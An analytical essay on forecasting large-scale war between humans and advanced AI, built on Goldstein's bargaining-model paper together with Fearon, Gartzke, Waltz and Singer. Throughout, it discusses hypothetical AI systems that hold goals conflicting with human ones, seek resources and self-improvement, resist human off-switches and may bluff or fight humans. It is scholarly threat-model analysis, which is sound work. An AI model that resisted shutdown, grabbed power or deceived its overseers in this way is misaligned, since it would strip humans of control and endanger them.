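# Level of analysis in forecasting large-scale conflict between humans and advanced AI

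## What a level of analysis is and what is being forecast

In the study of war, a level of analysis is the scale at which a researcher looks for the causes of an outcome. The causes may lie in the relation between the parties, inside one of them, or in a single decision-maker. The term comes from international relations, the study of how states deal with one another, and scholars have argued about it since around 1960. Anyone forecasting whether humans and advanced AI systems will fight must similarly choose whether to model the balance of power between them, the institutions and politics on each side, or the particular people and AI systems that will make the decisions.

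In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (*AI and Society*, 2025), Simon Goldstein models the balance of power. He calls this level of analysis unavoidable because we can say little today about the motives of future leaders or interest groups. This claim about what a forecaster can use is easy to confuse with the older and stronger claim that the balance of power is what really causes wars, but someone could accept either without the other.

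### One war, three accounts

The outbreak of the First World War is the usual teaching example because historians have found causes for it at every level. *Inevitability and War* (Nye, 2014) discusses all three levels.

One can tell the story of how war came in 1914 in terms of the power of states, without naming the Kaiser. German heavy industry overtook Britain's in the 1890s, and by 1914 Germany had 15 percent of the world's industrial production and Britain had 10 percent. Germany used part of that strength to build a navy. This alarmed Britain, which drew closer to France in 1904 and to Russia in 1907. Germany now saw itself as encircled and tightened its ties with Austria-Hungary. Russia was building railways with French money. In the 1890s the Russian army would have needed two or three months to bring all its troops to the German front, but by 1910 it needed eighteen days. The German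 war plan depended on beating France before Russia was ready, so some German leaders preferred a war in 1914 to a later one.

The story from inside the states is different. Austria-Hungary was a multinational empire whose elites feared that nationalism would break it up, and they went to war to weaken Serbia before it became a magnet for the empire's own Slavs. In Germany, according to the historian Fritz Fischer, a ruling coalition of landed aristocrats and big industrialists used expansion abroad as a substitute for reform at home. (Many historians now think Fischer overstated this, as Nye acknowledges.)

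At the individual level, Nye describes the Austrian emperor as a tired old man whom his general and his minister could steer, the Tsar as an isolated autocrat with incompetent ministers, and Kaiser Wilhelm II as an emotional blusterer who pushed Germany towards risky policies. The murder of Archduke Franz Ferdinand gave Vienna its occasion for war and also removed one of the people most likely to argue for restraint.

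These accounts are compatible, and Nye accepts parts of each, but a forecaster would have had trouble using them. Levy and Vasquez, in *The Outbreak of the First World War*, point out that many of the supposed causes, such as the rival alliances and the aristocratic cultures, had been in place for years. Crises broke out in 1905, 1908–1909, 1911 and 1912–1913, and none of them led to a general war. An explanation of why war broke out in 1914 therefore also has to explain why it did not break out earlier. Someone making a forecast in 1911 would already have had most of the structural evidence, but would have needed to know that these conditions were not yet enough to bring about a general war.

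### Waltz's images and Singer's three demands

Kenneth Waltz gave the three-way sorting its standard form in *Man, the State, and War* (1959), where he called the levels "images". In the first image, the causes of war lie in human nature and in particular leaders. In the second, they lie in the internal make-up of states. One of Waltz's examples is Lenin's theory that capitalist economies must keep opening new markets abroad. In the third, they lie in the international system, which Waltz called anarchic because no authority stands above the states to settle their disputes and enforce the result. A state that cares enough about an issue can rely only on its own power, and every state has to be ready for others to use theirs. Waltz gave the third image the most weight but did not think it sufficient. He saw the system as the framework, and leaders and domestic politics as the forces that produced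 actual policies.

Two years later, the political scientist J. David Singer asked in *The Level-of-Analysis Problem in International Relations* (1961) what a researcher gains and gives up by working at one level instead of another. He said that any model should describe its subject accurately, explain the causal relations in it, and offer some promise of reliable prediction. These requirements can conflict, so a researcher has to choose among them, much as a mapmaker who can't avoid distorting the globe on a flat map has to choose where distortion does least harm. Singer put explanation first, even if it made the description less accurate.

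He put prediction last and thought it required the least from a model. Anybody can predict that pressing the accelerator will make a slow car go faster, but few drivers could explain why. Likewise, he wrote, one can predict very reliably that a nation will respond to a military attack in kind, but the processes behind that response are much harder to understand.

Singer compared two levels, the international system and the nation. A model of the system treats states as "black boxes" or billiard balls. It assumes that they behave much alike and exaggerates the system's effect on them. Its explanations are weak because it yields correlations and leaves the causal links to be deduced. Singer thought its predictions should still be "reasonably satisfactory", even for individual states, so long as the forecaster describes the states and their behaviour in broad terms. A model of the nation gives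 richer description and better explanation but requires far more complicated research. Researchers must also address questions they can skip with a system model, such as where a nation's goals come from and whether to study the facts its leaders face or the facts as they perceive them. Singer judged that, despite this extra work, the national model's predictive power "would appear no greater" than the system model's.

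This is the most useful sentence in the article for anyone in Goldstein's position, but it should be read with some caution because Singer did not test the claim. His examples of easy prediction are regularities that everyone has seen many times, whereas war between great powers is irregular and infrequent. His one example from international politics concerns how a nation responds to an attack, not the harder question of whether anyone will attack. He also judges the two levels equally good for prediction. That supports forecasting from the relation between parties without detailed knowledge of what happens inside them, but it doesn't imply that forecasts from inside the parties must fail. He concludes that the choice depends on what one wants to predict, since a policy-maker wants to know how a particular nation will react to a particular move, while a scholar usually wants to know how a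 class of nations behaves.

### Levels, units and pairs

Ray (2001), in *Integrating Levels of Analysis in World Politics*, explains that Waltz sorted causes, while Singer mainly sorted the entities that a study describes. The usual way to avoid confusing the two is to use "level of analysis" for where the causes lie and "unit of analysis" for what each observation describes, such as one country or one pair of countries in a given year. A study whose unit is the pair can still include causes from every level, such as relative power, form of government and a president's temperament. Ray says that mixing causes in this way is fairly simple, since the researcher only has to add the extra variables to the model, though making theoretical sense of the mixture is harder.

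People go wrong when they apply a finding about one unit of analysis to another. Ray's main example is research on democracy and war. In 1989 Zeev Maoz and Nasrin Abdolali found that individual democracies were in general no less prone to conflict than other states, but that pairs of democracies rarely if ever fought each other. Across the whole system, a larger share of democracies went with more disputes. All three findings can be true together. Ten states make 45 pairs. If one state is a democracy, 9 pairs are mixed, meaning that only one of the two states is a democracy. If five are democracies, 25 pairs are mixed. If nine are democracies, only 9 pairs are mixed and the other 36 are fully democratic. If mixed pairs are the most prone to conflict, the spread of democracy would first increase conflict and later reduce it, as Nils Petter Gleditsch and Håvard Hegre argued in 1997. Later studies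 of the whole system have reached different conclusions about whether this rise and fall occurs.

Anyone forecasting conflict with AI can make the same mistake. Evidence that some type of AI system starts few fights overall would not show how it behaves towards humans who intend to switch it off. Even good evidence about one such pairing would reveal little about a world with thousands of them.

Many scholars treat the pair of parties as its own level, called dyadic. Ray quotes John Vasquez's complaint that Waltz and Singer had both left out this level, which was turning out to be the most important and the one at which researchers had been most successful in explaining the onset of past wars. Ray agrees that pairs are useful but cautions that standard data on them obscure which side did what to the other. The textbook *Causes of War* (Levy and Thompson, 2010) has one chapter on system-level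 theories and another on interactions between two states.

Goldstein calls his level structural and cites the system-level chapter of that textbook for the idea. But his model has only two parties, A and B, who divide one stock of resources or fight over it. No third party can join in, and there are no alliances. His "structural" causes are therefore the relative power of two parties and the incentives this gives them, regardless of who leads them. This is much narrower than Waltz's international system, and the difference matters because a two-party model of Austria-Hungary and Serbia in July 1914 would leave out Russia.

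### What would count as conflict, and with what

Goldstein defines war as any "large-scale, violent, sustained conflict" in pursuit of some goal. A war between human states and an AI state would qualify, and so would a civil war inside a country that humans and AI systems share. He notes that most wars today are civil wars. The AI side could be one very capable agent, a swarm of identical copies, or a corporation or government made up of different systems. A single act of sabotage would fall outside the definition because it is not sustained. An industrial accident would also fall outside it, even if it killed many people, because nobody is fighting for a goal.

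To make this definition precise, a forecaster has to put a number on "large-scale", such as a thousand deaths within a year, and decide whether "violent" includes digital conflict. Goldstein suggests that the main fighting might be over access to information or control of large parts of the internet. Such a campaign could be deliberate, long and ruinous but kill hardly anyone. Two forecasters who expect the same events will publish different probabilities if only one of them counts it as violent.

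The AI systems in question have goals that conflict with human goals, roughly human-level power, and the ability to reason strategically, which means they predict what other agents will decide and plan accordingly. Goldstein leaves out much weaker systems because they would pose little risk. He also leaves out vastly stronger ones, because models of strategic conflict do not apply when one side can crush the other while losing almost nothing, as when humans step on ant-hills. He calls systems with these three features AGI, for artificial general intelligence. "Advanced AI" is a looser name for the same thing.

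So the forecast is conditional. If C is large-scale conflict by some date and A is the existence of such systems in time to fight it, and if only such systems could be the AI side, then

P(C) = P(A) × P(C | A),

where the last term is the probability of conflict given that the systems exist. A forecaster who thinks the systems 20 percent likely and conflict with them 30 percent likely arrives at 6 percent overall. Another could reach the same 6 percent by thinking the systems 60 percent likely and conflict with them 10 percent likely. The choice of a level of analysis for the fighting bears on the last term, and these two forecasters disagree about it by a factor of three. Note also that conflicting goals are already part of A. A person who expects engineers to succeed in giving AI systems human values has a reason to lower P(A), and need not dispute anything Goldstein says about war.

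Even with the terms fixed, four questions remain: whether a conflict will happen, when, between whom, and how severe it will be. The First World War shows why answering one does not settle the others. Some scholars argue that if the assassination in 1914 had failed, another incident would soon have set off the same war, so only the date was uncertain. Nye replies that if no crisis had come until 1916, the delay could have meant no war at all, because the Russian railways would by then have used up Germany's margin of safety, and Germany might have felt unable to risk a war on two fronts. The local war between Austria-Hungary and Serbia spread across the continent within days, so a correct forecast of that war alone would have missed most of what mattered. Wars that seem alike when described can also differ enormously in severity. Nye compares 36,000 casualties in the war in which Prussia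 defeated Austria in 1866 with 1.3 million killed and wounded in the Battle of the Somme alone.

Slow causes such as industrial growth seem more useful for forecasting whether a conflict will occur over some decades than for forecasting when it will start to within a year. This is only a tendency, since the railway timetable was a structural fact and German planners could still learn something about dates from it.

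### How a forecast of a rare event earns its score

Wars are rare, which makes poor forecasts look good. In an invented example, 100 pairs of countries over ten years give 1,000 pair-years, and war breaks out in five of them. The base rate, meaning how often the event has happened among comparable cases, is 0.5 percent.

One way to grade forecasts is to count correct yes-or-no calls. Another is the Brier score, the average of (p − o)² over all the cases, where p is the probability that the forecaster gave and o is 1 if war came and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Now compare three forecasters. One always says "no war". One gives the base rate every time. The last has a model that picks out 20 pair-years as dangerous and gives them 20 percent each, and gives 0.1 percent to the other 980; four of the five wars turn out to be among the 20. Counting each 20 percent as a warning of war, the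 results are these:

| Forecast | Wars with a warning | Correct yes-or-no calls | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no war" | 0 of 5 | 99.5% | 0.00500 |
| Base rate every time | 0 of 5 | 99.5% | 0.00498 |
| Model with 20 warnings | 4 of 5 | 98.3% | 0.00420 |

The forecaster who never warns of anything gets 99.5 percent of the calls right and makes only five errors. The only model with any useful information makes 17, from 16 false alarms and one missed war. The Brier score ranks the three forecasts more sensibly, but all the scores are tiny, so "a Brier score of 0.005" can sound impressive even when the forecast has no useful information. The useful comparison is with the base rate's score. The model's is about 16 percent lower, a real but modest gain.

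Even that gain means little if the forecaster built the model on the same five wars. A model with enough variables can fit five cases perfectly by matching their accidental features. An out-of-sample test guards against this by checking the model on cases that weren't used to build it, such as those from the following ten years. Similarly, a theory gains little support from fitting a case that shaped it. Levy and Vasquez observe that the First World War shaped many theories of conflict and is also a common case for testing them, which they call a potentially serious problem.

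Always forecasting "no war" was a respectable position in 1914. In the preceding decades the great powers had usually settled their crises by conference and mediation, and 1914-1918-online's *July Crisis 1914* treats this history of "avoided wars" as essential background to the decisions of that summer. According to Levy and Vasquez, most observers expected the July crisis to end the same way. Someone who forecast "no general war" in each of the four earlier crises and again in July 1914 would have been right four times out of five, but the fifth crisis led to a war that killed some 20 million people. Neither the count of correct forecasts nor the Brier score gives that miss extra weight.

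Humans and AI systems have never fought a war, so a forecaster has no base rate for one and must use one from wars among humans. Wars between states and civil wars have different base rates, and choosing between them involves a guess about who the sides would be.

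## The structural view: model relative power and the incentives to fight

Humans and AI systems have never fought a war, so there are no past cases to count, but a forecaster can still ask whether the two sides would have good reasons to fight. Goldstein bases his argument on this question, looking at who would be likely to win, what each side would lose in a war, and whether each could trust the other to keep a deal. He doesn't try to predict who will be president at the time or what goals a particular AI system will have.

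### Why start from power?

His main reason for leaving motives out is our ignorance of them. He adds that competition among interest groups inside a state has less to do with the features of whatever party the state ends up attacking. (He returns briefly to scapegoating politicians and to democracy, but neither enters his model.)

This argument is weak on its own, because ignorance about motives does not show that we know enough about anything else. But Goldstein also relies on an idea that AI researchers call instrumental convergence. Whatever an AI system's final goals are, it will usually be better able to achieve them if it has more resources and more freedom of action, and if nobody can switch it off. If that is right, a forecaster can expect disputes over computing power, self-improvement and off-switches without knowing those goals. Something similar probably holds on the human side,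 since governments of very different kinds would want to keep the power to shut down a dangerous system. A forecaster could then infer enough about the parties' aims from their positions.

Goldstein also assumes that both parties mostly act rationally. He calls this a "worst-case scenario" because war may come even if each side plays its best strategy. The name is a little misleading, since a worst case usually means the case with the highest risk, and this assumption removes several causes of war, such as panic and hatred. But it lets him reach a conclusion that doesn't depend on anyone blundering. The result isn't an upper limit on the risk of war, nor is it strictly a lower limit, since an irrational leader might refuse a war that would have benefited their side.

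The model comes from the political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), which makes the same assumption for a different reason. Fearon thought that irrational leaders, and leaders who benefit from wars while others suffer the harm, matter a great deal in practice. He set them aside because nobody can say how much they matter without first knowing what rational, unified states would do. The need for this benchmark is a good reason to begin with the rational case, but it doesn't support the claim that forecasters have no alternative.

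### Why most disputes end in a deal

War is expensive, so two rational parties should prefer to agree in advance on roughly the result the war would have brought. Fearon complained that many familiar explanations of war don't address this. Even if no world government exists to stop an attack, or a state expects to gain more from fighting than it loses, that doesn't explain why the two sides can't find a deal they both prefer to war.

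Suppose that A and B dispute a stock of goods worth 1. If they fight, A wins with probability p. The war destroys a share d of the goods and the winner takes the rest. On average, then, A gets p(1 − d) from fighting and B gets (1 − p)(1 − d). Now let x be A's share under a peaceful deal, which leaves 1 − x for B. A will accept if x is at least p(1 − d), and B will accept if 1 − x is at least (1 − p)(1 − d). Both conditions hold when

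p(1 − d) ≤ x ≤ 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d).

This is the bargaining range, the set of divisions that both parties prefer to fighting, except at the two end points, where one party is indifferent. If p is 0.5 and d is 0.2, each side expects 0.4 from a war, so any deal that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6 is better for both. The preprint of Goldstein's paper gives the upper limit as (1 − p)(1 − d), which is B's share, not A's. In this example, that limit would be 0.4, the same as the lower limit, leaving only one possible deal. The error does not affect his argument.

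The range is always d wide, because d is what the parties save by not fighting. If A's chance of winning rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the range moves to between 0.64 and 0.84, so A gets more, but the width stays the same. In this model, if AI systems are stronger than humans, we should expect a deal that is bad for humans, but that strength alone is not a reason to expect war.

Fearon's version subtracts a cost of war for each side, measured relative to what that side hopes to gain. A party that cares intensely about the prize therefore has a low cost even if it expects heavy losses, so motives still affect the model through the cost term. Goldstein suggests that AI systems may care little about territory or physical resources, in which case a bombing campaign could destroy much of what humans value but little of what the AI side values. Instrumental convergence gives a forecaster some idea of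 what AI systems would try to obtain, but much less idea of which losses would matter to them.

The result also requires that the parties can divide what they are fighting over. An off-switch looks hard to divide, since it either works or it doesn't. Fearon thinks indivisibility is rarely the real obstacle, because parties can offer each other something else in return, take turns, or draw lots. Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that even when the parties can't split the prize, both prefer some agreements to fighting, and that the difficulty is getting them to keep one. For example, a party that loses the draw for an off-switch may still decide to fight for it.

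### When the two sides disagree about who would win

So far A and B have agreed about p. Suppose instead that A puts its own chance of winning at p<sub>A</sub>, while B puts A's chance at p<sub>B</sub>. A will now insist on at least p<sub>A</sub>(1 − d), and B will concede at most 1 − (1 − p<sub>B</sub>)(1 − d). No deal exists if A's minimum is higher than B's maximum, which happens when

p<sub>A</sub> − p<sub>B</sub> > d / (1 − d).

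With d at 0.2, the limit is 0.25. If A thinks its chance is 0.7 and B thinks A's chance is 0.4, A demands at least 0.56 and B offers at most 0.52, so they fight. If A's estimate were 0.6, A would settle for 0.48 and they could make a deal. This is an information failure. If at least one party is too optimistic, they can end up fighting without hating each other or changing what they want.

Fearon's example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, and most European observers agreed. The Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. The two sides' estimates of Japan's chance therefore differed by nearly 0.5, and by the formula above, a gap of 0.5 rules out any deal unless the war would destroy at least a third of what is at stake. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew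 more about the recent reforms in its own army. It could not just tell the Russians this, because they would have had no reason to believe it, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have given them time to prepare. An AI system that wanted to prove its ability to break into a power grid would face the same problem, since a demonstration would show the defenders what to repair.

Goldstein thinks that humans and AI systems would find it unusually hard to estimate their odds of winning a war against each other. Human armies usually have a record of earlier wars, known weapons and known budgets. Humans and AI systems would have no record of earlier wars with each other, and much of the fighting might be digital. Biological and chemical weapons might be useless against AI systems. AI systems can also behave unpredictably in situations unlike those in their training and testing, and even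 their developers have little insight into how they make decisions. Test scores don't help much, because nobody knows how to convert a percentage of correct answers into a probability of winning a war.

His evidence on testing is from 2023 and 2024, but AI systems' abilities are still hard to measure. METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that its figures above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The best systems had reached about that level by then. METR's tasks do not test fighting, however.

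Goldstein recognises that two sides can find the odds hard to judge and still agree on them. If both found the odds equally hard to judge, they might both settle on 50 percent and make a deal. He gives three reasons to expect their estimates to differ. AI systems may analyse evidence quite differently from humans. Many people doubt that AI systems could ever be real agents, so human leaders may take victory for granted and see nobody to negotiate with. And each side has a reason to bluff, which is more likely to work when nobody can check its claims.

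Only the last of these fits the assumption that both parties are rational. Fearon follows the economist John Harsanyi in holding that rational parties with the same information should reach the same estimate. Their estimates can differ only if one knows something the other doesn't, and even then each should realise that its estimate is incomplete. If two parties draw different conclusions from the same facts because the facts are complicated, at least one of them is reasoning imperfectly.

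This doesn't make the disagreement less likely. Fearon even suspected that imperfect reasoning might explain more disagreements about relative power than secrets do. A rational leader who meets stubborn resistance in a crisis should consider that the other side may be stronger than expected, yet Fearon did not know of a single clear case in which a leader had reasoned this way. But Goldstein's list depends on overconfidence among human leaders, which is a fact about the people who make the decisions. That weakens the claim that a forecaster can work from structure alone.

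### When one side is growing stronger

A war can also start when both sides agree about the odds of winning, if those odds are changing. The side that is gaining strength can't credibly promise not to exploit it later. This is a commitment problem, in which an acceptable bargain exists but one side can't be trusted to keep it.

In the simplest version, the two sides divide goods worth 1 in each of two rounds. Suppose humans are the declining side and AI systems the rising side, so humans would win a war in the first round with probability p<sub>1</sub> and a war in the second with a lower probability, p<sub>2</sub>. Assume that the AI side makes the offers, and that a war in the first round settles both rounds because the winner keeps everything the war has not destroyed.

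If humans attack at once, they can expect 2p<sub>1</sub>(1 − d). If they wait, the AI side can try to buy them off. The most it can give them in the first round is everything, which is 1. In the second round, however, it will give them only as much as they could get by fighting then, which is p<sub>2</sub>(1 − d). It may promise more today, but once it is stronger it has no reason to pay. Humans therefore attack if

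2p<sub>1</sub>(1 − d) > 1 + p<sub>2</sub>(1 − d).

If p<sub>1</sub> = 0.8 and d = 0.1, attacking is worth 1.44 to humans and waiting is worth at most 1 + 0.9p<sub>2</sub>, so they attack if they expect their chance of winning to fall below about 0.49. They do so even though both sides could do better with an enforceable promise, such as one to share the goods 80 to 20 in both rounds. Humans can have this incentive without fearing a later attack by AI systems, and Fearon stresses that the declining side in such a war fears the peace it will have to accept.

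In this version, humans start the preventive war, and the same condition implies that they do so while they still have the upper hand. If d is 0.1 and humans have only an even chance today, attacking is worth 0.9, and they do better by taking the first round's goods, however weak they later become. Goldstein notes that the rising side might see this coming and strike first.

Both results depend heavily on how destructive the war would be:

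| Share destroyed by war (d) | Largest gap between estimates that still leaves a deal | Humans with a 0.8 chance now attack if they expect it to fall below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.49 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.17 |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | never |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | never |

They depend just as heavily on how far ahead the parties look. In Fearon's own model the rounds never end, and each is worth somewhat less to the parties than the one before. If each round is worth 90 percent of the previous one, and p<sub>1</sub> and d stay at 0.8 and 0.1, humans attack if they expect their chance to fall below about 0.77 instead of 0.49, so a small decline is now enough. The AI side can still hand over everything in the first round, but one round's gain does little to offset a permanent loss of bargaining power.

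Powell argues that large, rapid shifts of power are behind several kinds of war that scholars usually treat separately, including preventive wars and wars over strategic territory. He also thinks that explanations of war based on missing information give a strange account of some cases. Britain made concessions to Germany in the 1930s while it was unsure what Hitler wanted, and it fought because it became more and more confident that it faced an opponent it was unwilling to satisfy. If humans were in a similar position, better information about an AI system's aims could make war more likely.

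Goldstein gives three reasons to expect a large shift. AI systems improve predictably as developers use more data and computing power, they sometimes acquire an ability suddenly, and they may increasingly do the work of improving AI themselves. The research he cites for this dates from 2014 to 2024. More recent figures also show fast growth. METR (January 2026), in *Time Horizon 1.1*, estimated the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human needs, that AI systems complete half the time. Since 2024 this had doubled every 89 days, compared with about every seven months over the period from 2019 to 2025. (METR later corrected its method, which cut the values for recent models by up to 20 percent, and other estimates put the doubling time at around four months.)

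Whether AI's power grows in jumps may matter more than how fast it grows. Goldstein cites Fearon's 1996 work, which found that rational parties may be able to keep adjusting their bargain if power shifts smoothly. As evidence of sudden jumps in AI, Goldstein relies on *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), in which Wei and colleagues found that models trained with more computing power suddenly improved on various tests. The average of many abilities can rise smoothly while single abilities jump, and a single ability, such as breaking into computer networks, might decide a war.

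Compromise is also harder when the thing in dispute is itself a source of power. Goldstein discusses two examples, a right for AI systems to improve themselves and an off-switch that humans control. Whoever gets their way on either will be stronger in the next negotiation. He concludes that no obvious compromise is possible, since even a limited right to self-improvement shifts some power. This seems too strong. Fearon found that such disputes lead to war only if the smallest concession the parties can make would abruptly change the odds of winning. A series of bargains might hold if humans could allow self-improvement in small steps and check each one, but not if one more step could suddenly make a system unbeatable.

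Fearon also points out that a rising party may want to limit its own growth to avoid an attack. He gives this interpretation of the old European practice of compensation, in which states that gained territory were expected to let their rivals gain some too. If an AI party could limit its own growth in a way that humans could verify, the commitment problem would therefore largely disappear.

### Limits that both sides would recognise

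Goldstein's third concern is what would happen once a war had begun. Human wars often stay limited. The parties may leave cities alone, refrain from using gas or nuclear weapons, or confine the fighting to one region. He represents the choice with a game in which the first number in each cell is the payoff to humans and the second is the payoff to the AI side:

| | AI side fights a total war | AI side fights a limited war |
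|---|---|---|
| Humans fight a total war | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3, 0 |
| Humans fight a limited war | 0, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.4 |

Both sides do best if both hold back, but a side that holds back alone gets its worst outcome. With these payoffs, each side should hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to do so. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that this confidence often comes from focal points, meaning obvious stopping places that each side expects the other to notice. A shoreline is one example, because an army crossing an island has no equally obvious place to stop before it reaches the water. Another is the line between nuclear and conventional weapons.

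Such limits work best if both sides have similar things to lose, because each spares the other's civilians partly to protect its own. Goldstein doubts that AI systems would have cities or land for humans to spare, or that they would have civilians, since any general-purpose system could join the fighting. Their data centres might be inside human cities, so humans could hardly attack them without harming the cities too. Distance would also give little protection. Human armies weaken as they move further from home, which gives rivals on different continents some security, but digital attacks do not obviously weaken with distance.

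Fearon doubts that this type of game explains war, because communication would seem to resolve it easily. Humans and AI systems could presumably talk to each other, but with the payoffs above, talking is not enough. A side that secretly intends total war gets 0.3 if the other side holds back and only 0.1 if the other side doesn't, so it would also promise restraint. The parties need a reason to believe each other, as well as a clear line to agree on. Goldstein borrows one idea for creating such lines from the physicist Leo Szilard, who proposed published "price lists" for military acts. For instance, each human city might be matched with a particular cluster of computers, so that each side would know what it would lose by attacking.

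A lack of focal points makes a war worse, but it is less clear that it makes war more likely to start. If both sides foresee that any war will become total, they should expect it to destroy more. A larger d widens the bargaining range, and in the table above it is enough to make a preventive attack irrational. So this danger partly offsets the other two. A forecaster who simply adds up Goldstein's reasons would miss this, and could overstate the probability of war while understating its severity.

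### What can a forecaster do with the model?

Fearon anticipated and accepted the objection that secrets and the absence of a world government are always present, so they can't explain why one dispute leads to war and another doesn't. His two mechanisms show how rational parties could end up fighting, but researchers still have to find out which observable conditions trigger those mechanisms.

Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, argued that researchers will never find enough evidence to predict wars caused by information failures. If a visible fact shows that a country is more willing to fight than average, its opponent can see this too and will make a better offer, so the fact changes the terms of the deal instead of causing a war. Wars come from what the opponent could not see, and an outside forecaster is unlikely to see it either. Gartzke compares this to poker, where nobody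 would bother to bet if everyone knew everyone else's cards, and to share prices, which already reflect public news and so move only on surprises. Researchers can identify the many pairs of states that will not fight, but among the pairs that are ready to fight, predicting which ones will do so is hardly better than tossing a coin.

He illustrated this with two sides dividing $100, each with an even chance of winning a war. War costs A $20. Only B knows its own cost, which is equally likely to be anything from zero to C dollars, where C is at most 50. A makes a single demand, and B either accepts it or fights. A larger demand gains A more if B accepts but makes war more likely. Gartzke calculated that war would break out half the time. Coletta and Gartzke (2003), in *Testing War in the Error Term*, corrected this because the proof had ignored the effect of A's own cost on its demand. The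 correct probability is 1/2 − 10/C, which is 30 percent if C is 50 and 10 percent if C is 25. The probability is zero if C is 20 or less.

With the correction, the probability of war is no longer always one half. It falls as A's cost of war rises, and it rises as A becomes less certain about B. But to calculate it, a forecaster would have to measure how the parties themselves weigh the costs of a war, and Coletta and Gartzke doubt that researchers could do this well enough. They add that if A's cost and the range of B's possible costs change together, it may be hard to tell even whether the risk has risen or fallen.

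Gartzke's argument assumes that the parties' beliefs are right on average, which may not hold in a conflict with AI. If human leaders consistently underrate AI systems, as Goldstein expects, an outsider who knows about this bias could predict some wars that the leaders don't see coming. Gartzke quotes Fearon making a similar point, that academics can out-predict leaders only if the leaders have significant biases. But structure alone explains only the unpredictable information failures. To forecast the more predictable ones, which come from bias, a forecaster has to study how the decision-makers think, which is another level of analysis.

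Commitment problems are a better reply because they don't require secrets. Both sides can know that power is shifting, and an outsider can track the shift through test results, spending and data centre construction. Gartzke exempts commitment problems from his main conclusion for this reason, although he thinks wars of this kind are rare. He argues that if fighting eventually leads to a settlement both sides can trust, they should be able to agree on it before the war. If no such settlement exists, they will have to fight until one of them can't continue, and that prospect is so terrible that they will avoid it in all but extreme cases.

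This objection has some force but is weaker for AI than for states, because a war could destroy the data centres and chip factories that AI's growth depends on, and so end the shift in power that caused it. Humans could seek the same result peacefully through a verified limit on growth, but if verification fails, war achieves something that a treaty can't. If Gartzke is right, though, his argument supports a forecast that conflicts caused by shifting power will be infrequent and very severe. He finds some support for this in civil wars, where he thinks commitment problems are more common and where more of the fighting continues until one side is defeated.

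Observing a shift in power also doesn't reveal its cause or its effect on the chance of war. No AI test measures the chance of winning, and the model depends on the shift that leaders expect. History also gives reason for caution. German leaders in 1914 feared Russia's growing strength, and this made them more willing to risk war. But Fearon finds it hard to argue that the fear alone produced the war, because they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

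None of this yields a probability of war, because the result depends on guesses about the model's inputs. Suppose, for illustration, that two forecasters accept the two-round model with p<sub>1</sub> = 0.8 and d = 0.1. The first thinks humans' later chance of winning is equally likely to be anything between 0.3 and 0.7, which makes the probability of a preventive war 47 percent. The second uses a range of 0.4 to 0.8 and gets 22 percent. If they switch to the version with endless rounds, their answers become 100 percent and 91 percent. This modest change in the assumptions shifts their estimates by more than their disagreement about humans' later chance of winning does.

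The structural view is still useful for deciding which news should change a forecast, and in which direction. A report that AI systems have become more powerful matters less than evidence that they will soon become much more powerful still. Sudden jumps in power raise the risk more than steady growth does. Growing trade between humans and AI systems should lower the risk, because both sides would lose more by fighting. A way to verify limits on AI development should also lower it, as should tests that both sides accept as a guide to their relative strength. A forecaster could also watch the gap between what officials believe about AI capabilities and what the people who test them report, which is already visible today.

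All of this applies only while the two sides are fairly close in power. Suppose the AI side has a 0.99 probability of winning and the war would destroy only 1 percent of the goods. A bargaining range still exists, but every deal in it leaves humans with between 1 and 2 percent of the goods. A difference of little more than 0.01 between the two sides' estimates of the AI side's chance of winning would eliminate this range. The stronger side has so little to lose by fighting that it has hardly any reason to negotiate, which is why Goldstein confines his argument to a wide "middle" of the range of AI capabilities.

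How long the model applies depends on how quickly AI systems pass through that middle range. Rapid growth in their power makes a preventive war more likely, but it also shortens this period. If AI systems went from roughly human-level power to overwhelming power within a few months, humans might not have time to recognise the shift, let alone bargain over it. A forecast from this model leaves out whatever happens once AI systems have overwhelming power, including catastrophes that would kill more people than a war between equals.

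## The national-level view: model institutions, firms and internal politics

The bargaining model treats each side as a single decision-maker who bears all of that side's gains and losses, but real leaders rarely do. A president might win an election by going to war while soldiers and taxpayers bear most of the losses. Two sides could therefore fight even if they agreed about who would win and trusted each other to keep a deal.

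In the late 1980s Levy complained in *Domestic Politics and War* that political scientists' leading theories of war all left out domestic politics, although historians gave it a great deal of space in their accounts of particular wars. For example, he cited James Joll's judgement that Austria-Hungary's foreign policy was "wholly the product of its internal problems".

### Why don't democracies fight each other?

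The best evidence that institutions matter is the democratic peace, the pattern in Ray's example that democracies hardly ever fight one another. Levy put the number of such wars over two centuries at between zero and less than a handful, depending on how one defines democracy. Democracies never fought on opposite sides in the wars that drew in nearly all the great powers. He thought the pattern was as close to an empirical law as the study of international relations had come. Most of the studies set a low bar for democracy. One counted a country as a democracy if it held regular elections with opposition parties, at least 10 percent of adults could vote, and the parliament was at least as powerful as the executive.

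The democratic peace holds only between democracies, which is a problem for Kant's explanation. Kant expected citizens to hesitate to go to war because they would suffer the hardships themselves, but that should make democracies more peaceful towards everyone. Levy adds that democracies' wars were about as severe as those of other states.

Another explanation is that democracies share norms of compromise and expect each other to follow them. Jackson and Morelli, in *Political Bias and War*, look at leaders' incentives instead. If each leader gains and loses from a war in the same proportions as the country does, the two countries can always find a payment that both prefer to fighting, provided that the recipient can commit to peace. A single leader with a large enough personal stake in war can prevent such a deal. That would explain why democracies keep the peace with each other but still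 fight dictatorships.

These explanations lead to different predictions about AI. If the peace depends on voters who fear hardship, giving AI systems the vote may do little, because a system with backup copies may have little to fear. If it depends on shared norms, it matters how closely AI systems resemble humans. On Jackson and Morelli's account, neither fearful voters nor shared norms are essential, and a forecaster should ask whether those who decide for the AI side share its gains and losses. When Levy wrote, nobody had rigorously tested the competing explanations.

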